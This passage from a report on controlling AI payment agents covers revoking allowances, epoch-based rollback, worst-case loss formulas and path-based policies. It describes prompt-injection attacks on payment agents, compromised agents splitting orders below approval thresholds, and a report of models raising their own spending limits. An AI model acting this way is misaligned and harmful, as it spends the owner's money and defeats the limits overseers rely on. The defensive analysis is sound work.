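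Some permissions leave the enforcement point's control as soon as the agent creates them. The main example is an allowance on Ethereum. If the agent lets C's payment contract withdraw up to 200 USDC later, the USDC contract records the allowance. When C's contract collects the money, the USDC contract checks its own record and the balance. It doesn't call the agent's account, so the account can't compare epochs.

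C can therefore still collect $200 after the noon cut, even if the account rejects every request from the agent or the owner has cancelled the session key. In the account's records, the agent used its authority in the morning, when it granted the allowance, and C is only drawing on that allowance.

To stop C, the owner must have the account set C's allowance to zero. This takes a separate transaction for each recipient and each token, and C may withdraw the money before the transaction takes effect. She also has to know which allowances exist, so the account should record each one it grants. The procedure for cutting the policy should set the allowances to zero in the same change and show her any money that recipients have already withdrawn.

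The owner has more options with a signed permit, which is an outstanding authorisation but grants no allowance until somebody submits it. If the token contract checks the signature through the account, the account can reject the permit because it carries an old epoch. Once somebody has submitted the permit, it becomes an ordinary allowance and the old epoch no longer blocks it.

Avoiding lasting allowances is easier than cancelling them when the policy changes. The policy can let the agent pay suppliers by direct transfer only. If a service can collect money only through an allowance, the account can grant the exact amount, let the service collect it, and set any remaining allowance to zero, all in one transaction.

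The same problem occurs outside blockchains. An agent may give a supplier the firm's card number for a subscription, or create a standing order at the bank. Changing the agent's policy doesn't affect either arrangement, so the owner has to cancel the subscription with the supplier and the standing order with the bank.

### The cost of cancelling harmless work

Requiring the current epoch cancels the $80 payment to A, even though the new policy allows it. If the owner had instead raised the cap to $600 at noon, ACCA would have cancelled all three authorisations, even though none of them broke either policy. Shajari keeps one epoch for everything the agent may do, so any change to the agent's authority affects all its outstanding work. He suggests separate epochs for different tasks, resources or kinds of action as a possible extension, but hasn't built them.

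When a change only loosens the policy, the enforcement point could avoid cancelling outstanding authorisations by storing the lowest epoch it will still accept. Every change of authority raises the current epoch, but only a tightening or a mixed change raises the lowest acceptable one. Raising the cap to $600 would create epoch 8 and leave epoch 7 acceptable, because the new policy still permits everything the old one did. In the original example, the cut to $100 makes 8 both the current and the lowest acceptable epoch. When the old limits return as epoch 9, the lowest acceptable epoch stays at 8, so an authorisation for A that the service reissued after the cut still works, but the three marked 7 do not. This is safe only if the enforcement point can distinguish a loosening from a mixed change, including any effect on running totals. If it can't, it should cancel all outstanding authorisations.

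The service can also reissue the authorisations that the new policy still allows. As soon as the owner tightens the policy, the service checks the three old authorisations against it, issues a new one for $80 to A and leaves those for B and C invalid. The agent loses no time, and the payments to B and C can't become valid again later. If the remaining authorisations together exceed the new cap, someone has to choose among them. For example, three orders from A for $60, $50 and $40 total $150, which is over the $100 cap, and the firm may need the $50 order most.

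Automatic reissue suits a budget cut but not a suspected attack. If planted text has influenced the agent, the $80 order from A may be as fraudulent as the toner order, even though it complies with the new policy. The owner's controls could offer two buttons, one to lower the limits and keep the permissions that still fit, and one to cancel all permissions.

Cancelling an authorisation doesn't cancel the order behind it. B may have dispatched $150 of paper that morning and expect payment under its contract with the firm. The enforcement point should refuse the payment and notify the owner that the order is now unpaid, so that she can approve the payment separately or send the goods back.

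A party that may only tighten the policy can misuse cancellation too. A compromised fraud monitor could lower the cap by $1 every few minutes and cancel the agent's authorisations each time, so any order that waits longer than that between approval and payment would never finish. The owner can limit how often the monitor may trigger a new epoch, or let it restrict future approvals immediately while she decides whether to cancel old ones.

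### Why a rollback needs a new epoch

After a mistaken change, an owner may want to restore yesterday's policy from a backup. If the backup includes the epoch, restoring it reverses the change to the limits but also returns the epoch to 7. The old authorisations for B and C then match again, which undoes their cancellation.

Going back to epoch 7 also causes trouble at the next change. If the owner then restricts the policy to $200 a day for supplier B only, the system calls the new policy epoch 8. But an earlier epoch 8 allowed $100 a day for supplier A. An unused authorisation from that period for $80 to A now carries the current epoch number, although the current policy doesn't allow payments to A. An enforcement point that checked only the number would pay it.

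A rollback should therefore copy the old limits into a new policy with a number the system has never used. ACCA does this when authority recovers. In one of Shajari's tests, an agent could trade up to $10,000 per order in normal market conditions under epoch 1. When conditions became unfamiliar, epoch 2 reduced the maximum to $1,000 and removed the agent's right to trade with real money. When the market returned to normal, epoch 3 restored the agent's former authority.

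This works only if restoring a backup neither erases the counter nor resets it to an earlier value. The owner can keep the counter on a blockchain or in separate storage that nobody can roll back, such as a hardware counter that only increases. If she has lost the latest value, she should choose a number well above any in the logs or surviving authorisations. The same counter would let an enclave that reads its policies from an outside database reject an old policy even if its stamp is genuine.

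Goujon claims that in his AAM/5C design, every action the enforcement point admits carries a verified authorisation. The claim assumes that the keys are intact, that every path has a correct enforcement point, and that the executed action is identical to the verified one. For a purchasing agent, verification has to include checking that the authorisation is current, because the $200 authorisation for C has a genuine signature, an unused one-time number and four days left before it expires, and after a careless rollback it would also have the right epoch.

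## What can a compromised agent still do within its rules?

Even if the agent can't reach the owner key, its session key can't change the policy, and no old authorisation survives revocation, an attacker who takes over the purchasing agent can still spend its budget. The owner can calculate the possible loss in advance from the spending cap, the length of the session, and the time she needs to notice the attack and revoke the key.

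### The largest direct loss

Let C be the daily cap. Let T be the attacker's time in days, from the moment he gains control until the session key expires or the owner cancels it, whichever comes first. A period of T days touches at most ⌈T⌉ + 1 calendar dates, where ⌈T⌉ is T rounded up to a whole number. The attacker can spend the full cap on each date, so

maximum loss = C × (⌈T⌉ + 1).

A seven-day session that starts at midday on a Monday ends at midday the following Monday, so it includes parts of eight calendar days. With a cap of $500 per calendar day, an attacker who controls the agent throughout the session can spend $4,000. An owner who multiplied $500 by seven would expect to lose at most $3,500.

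If the owner stops the attack after 30 hours, T is 1.25 and she can lose at most $1,500. An attacker who starts at 11 p.m. on Monday can spend $500 before midnight, $500 on Tuesday and $500 early on Wednesday before losing access at 5 a.m. If he starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, the 30 hours fall on only two dates and he can take $1,000. He could also take $1,000 in two minutes around midnight.

The table shows how other limits change these figures. All the sessions start at midday.

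| Limits | Nobody notices before the key expires | Owner stops the attack after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per calendar day, seven-day session | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| $500 in any 24 hours, seven-day session | $3,500 | $1,000 |
| $500 per calendar day and $2,000 in total, seven-day session | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $500 per calendar day, one-day session | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A rolling window counts everything the agent has spent in the previous 24 hours, so the budget doesn't reset at midnight. The most the agent can spend falls to C × ⌈T⌉. The enforcement point has to store the time and amount of each recent payment, whereas a calendar cap needs only one running total.

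A total cap protects an owner who never notices the attack. It also interrupts legitimate work, because an agent that normally spends $400 a day reaches a $2,000 cap after five days and then needs a new signature from the owner.

Shorter sessions work well against a stolen key, since the thief has to steal the next one too. They help much less if the owner's software automatically gives the same compromised agent a new key each day, because the agent can then keep acting until somebody notices.

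Faster detection also has a limit, because software can spend $500 in seconds. An alarm that takes an hour to act can't save the first day's budget, so only a lower cap can reduce that loss. Cloudflare, which is launching wallets for agents, argues that an owner can worry less about an agent responsible for $10 than about one responsible for $1,000, and so can let it explore more freely.

The formula assumes that the enforcement point counts simultaneous payments against the same total. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, Cloudflare hasn't published how its allowance works when an agent makes several payments at once. Old authorisations and incorrectly compared caps can also make the loss exceed the formula's figure.

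### Losses that the sum leaves out

The formula measures money paid out. Refunds and usable goods may reduce the real loss, but the cap doesn't limit some kinds of harm.

A trading agent can lose money through bad prices even if its rules cap the size of each trade. For example, selling $500 of assets for $300 complies with a $500 cap. On a public blockchain, an outsider can also exploit the agent's trades without taking it over. *SoK* describes the sandwich attack, in which someone sees the agent's pending purchase, buys first to raise the price, and sells after the agent has paid too much. A policy can reduce such losses by setting a worst acceptable price relative to a reference price, as long as the agent can't choose where the reference price comes from.

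The purchasing agent may also know what the firm pays each supplier. If it sends supplier B's prices to supplier A, the firm loses its bargaining position even though the agent has spent nothing. Orders on credit can also escape the spending cap. An agent that may accept 30-day payment terms could order $20,000 of toner today without paying anything, so the enforcement point should count an order against the budget when the agent places it.

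An agent that stays within its limits can still harm people other than its owner. Many agents run on similar models, so one false news item might lead thousands of them to sell the same asset. Each would stay within its own limits while the price collapsed. *SoK* concludes that controls on individual agents can't prevent this and recommends circuit breakers for whole markets. It also warns of structuring, which means splitting a large transfer into payments small enough to avoid a legal reporting requirement. A low cap on each payment doesn't prevent structuring.

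### How permitted steps add up

If the firm requires a manager's approval for any order above $100, a compromised agent can still buy $400 of toner by placing four orders of $100. Each order passes the check, so the manager never hears of the purchase.

A compromised agent that is allowed to read a customer database and send email can leak the database using only those permissions, although many legitimate tasks also use both.

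Making the check on each request more detailed doesn't solve this. If a check keeps no record of earlier requests and permits the database read and the email separately, it also permits one after the other. To prevent the combination, the owner would have to forbid one of them in every task.

A daily cap records only the amount spent. InfoQ criticises Cloudflare Wallets for this limitation. The owner can set an allowance, a list of merchants and a maximum transaction size, but she can't forbid the agent to pay two vendors for the same thing within an hour.

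The enforcement point also has to record the right information. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one switch to an alternative. The business then decides to switch the recipient of the 12 units, but the payments fall due before the enforcement point can verify that decision.

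Suppose the enforcement point caps the total that alternative recipients may receive, to limit switching. The cap must be at least 12 units to allow the legitimate switch. A compromised agent can then pay 12 to the original recipient, who should no longer get it, and 4 to each of the other three alternatives. All 24 units go to the wrong people, although the payer approved each payment as a possibility.

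If the enforcement point counts switches instead and allows only one, the agent can misdirect at most 12 + 4 = 16 units. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can lower this limit with the same information. One plan the payer approved is to pay 12 to the original recipient and switch one of the small payments, so an enforcement point that doesn't know which plan is current has to allow it. When each alternative payment equals the original and the payer allows up to q switches, the unavoidable loss is the sum of the 2q largest payments, or of all the payments if there are fewer than 2q.

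Counting switches reduced the worst-case loss by 10% to 17% on two sets of adapted payment data, and by less than 3% on a third. Verifying the current plan before paying would reduce that loss to zero, so an agent's software should delay any payment that can wait until this check is done.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, propose a general way to take earlier steps into account. They call the sequence of an agent's steps its path. Before each new step, a policy engine evaluates every policy j as a function

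π_j(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, s is the step it wants to take, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate policy j. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step.

Instead of rereading the whole path each time, the engine keeps a few values and updates them after every step, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. The example policy against leaks gives an outgoing email a score of 0.8 if the agent has read data with a sensitivity of 4 out of 5, and zero if it has read nothing sensitive.

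Enforcing some policies also requires the shared record. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory work separate from its trading. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help, neither agent has broken a rule on its own, and the problem is visible only in a record that covers both.

The engine combines the scores into

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j),

which is meant to be the probability that the step violates at least one policy. Depending on v, the engine lets the step proceed, pauses it for a person to review, or blocks it and ends the task.

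This approach can enforce any rule that depends on facts the engine has recorded. For the purchasing agent, it could total the day's orders from each supplier and require the manager's approval once a total passes $100, which would catch the four toner orders. It could also refuse a second order for the same item within an hour.

The probabilities are harder to justify. Nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' work to test whether a score of 0.7 means a violation seven times in ten. The formula for v is also accurate only if the policies fail independently. If two rules each give a suspicious email a score of 0.5, the combined score is 0.75, even if both scores are based on the same fact. A payment system can avoid both problems by using yes-or-no rules, as six of the paper's eight example policies do.

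Kaptein and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent able to run code might bypass the engine, or hide several actions inside a script that the engine treats as one step. They assume that agents don't plan their paths to stay below the thresholds, which they consider reasonable for current agents but fragile. This assumption looks weak for payments, because a person directing a compromised agent has good reason to spread the toner orders over four days, and Breckenridge and colleagues found models raising their own spending limits even without an attacker. Kaptein and colleagues' proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Two of its authors work at Kyvvu, the company whose product it uses as an example.

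*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, takes an agent's earlier steps into account without using scores. The owner lists events, such as reading a protected ledger, and the permissions the agent loses after each one. The agent doesn't receive the ledger's contents until every enforcement point has confirmed the loss. In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent compares two ledgers with a payment processor's report. Once it reads the ledgers, it can no longer contact the processor or the vendor's support desk, but it can still post a summary to the finance team.

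Every such change removes permissions, which return only in a newly authorised task. A compromised agent could still put confidential figures in the summary. Silverlock says that the mechanism doesn't prove that every permitted output is safe.

### Why a permitted payment may still be wrong

Suppose the agent pays supplier B $120 for paper while the firm's storeroom is full. The recipient is on the list, the amount is under the cap, and nothing suspicious came before. The policy covers who gets the money and how much, but whether the purchase serves the owner depends on her stock, her plans and the prices elsewhere.

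In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not what the family asked for.

An attacker can cause the same kind of failure on purpose, as *Whispers of Wealth* showed with planted product descriptions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) proposes a defence for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, but when a merchant has steered the agent towards a more expensive product, the defence can only ask the user to confirm the spending.

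In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a fixed check on the recipient and amount of each transfer. People had written 4,371 attacks on a payment agent during a public competition with prizes. Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models connected to a simulated bank, with and without the check. Where the policy restricted recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

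In 25,370 of the runs with the check, the agent still paid an approved recipient after receiving an attacker's messages. Uchibeke warns that a permitted payment is "not an acquittal", because the list of approved recipients doesn't show whether the payment had a real business purpose or whether someone had manipulated the model. These payments weren't necessarily harmful, since the agent's instructions allowed many of them.

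Owners can express part of an agent's purpose as conditions that software can check. Wagman suggests recording conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which an enforcement point could apply if merchants stated their refund terms in a standard form. The purchasing firm could require every order to match a request that an employee had entered in a system the agent can't write to, so an order for toner that nobody had requested would fail. But no simple rule can determine whether a hotel is pleasant enough to justify its price.

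A person can make that judgement by approving each purchase, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear because it removes much of the point of having an agent. She also notes that there is no settled rule for who pays when an agent makes a poor choice within its budget. The loss could fall on the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company. Until a rule is settled, an owner should plan to bear the whole loss.

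### Does key separation only move trust?

A sceptic could object that the firm has merely replaced one trusted party with several. It no longer has to trust the agent with the limits, but it has to trust the owner to sign sensible changes, the policy's author to foresee what could go wrong, and the enforcement point to apply the policy correctly.

Zheng and colleagues assume a trusted payer and a trusted enforcement point. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats agents as untrusted but assumes that the software checking their requests and the services supplying facts such as running totals can be trusted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's protocol, counts developers and operators among the possible attackers because someone who runs the checking software could weaken it or steal its keys.

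Trust can also become more concentrated when many firms rely on the same enforcement point. A compromised agent may cost one firm $4,000, but a flaw in an enforcement point that serves a thousand firms could expose all of them. The cap might not limit the loss, because the flawed component applies it.

Defenders of key separation reply that the trusted parts can be smaller, simpler and easier to inspect than the agent. Silverlock argues for reducing what an agent can do, so that there is less to judge, and for a boundary that operators can examine and test. An enforcement point approves the $120 payment to B by finding one name on a list of three and comparing two numbers. A programmer can test every branch of that code, but nobody can test a language model that thoroughly.

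In one group of attacks in Uchibeke's benchmark, the attackers' messages contained a fake confirmation that a recipient had passed verification. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, seven models acted on it and paid forbidden recipients in a total of 111 runs. None of the attacks worked with a separate check in place, because the check looked up the recipient and ignored the conversation.

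The benchmark can't rule out occasional failures of such a check. Its runs with restricted recipients came from 790 separate attack sessions, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.38% per session at 95% confidence. The models also rarely failed without the check. Five of the 14 never paid a forbidden recipient, and a single session produced 67 of the 140 failures. The study didn't test how often the check would block legitimate work. Uchibeke's company developed the check.

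The same benchmark also supports the sceptic. When the policy allowed payments to anyone, attackers obtained payments about as often with the check as without it. The check worked correctly in both cases, so the protection depended on whoever wrote the policy. Google's protocol similarly relies on constraints in the signed mandates to limit what a manipulated agent can do, but Louck and colleagues found that one of its sample shopping agents leaves those constraints empty.

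Small programs can also contain serious mistakes. ERC-8196 lacks a rule on who may register a policy, and auditors found ways around the spending limits in wallet contracts that had passed hundreds of tests. But the auditors found those flaws by reading the code, and the developers could fix them and check the fixes. The evidence that simple parts are safe is therefore weaker than the evidence that the trusted parts are easier to inspect.

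The reply becomes weaker the more the owner relies on the enforcement point to judge purpose. To decide whether the firm needs $120 of paper, the enforcement point might use a second language model that reads the same product pages as the agent, and text planted in those pages could mislead both. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, a judging model let through every substituted file with a plausible name. A second model can still be useful as an alarm if it can stop payments but can't approve any that the fixed rules forbid.
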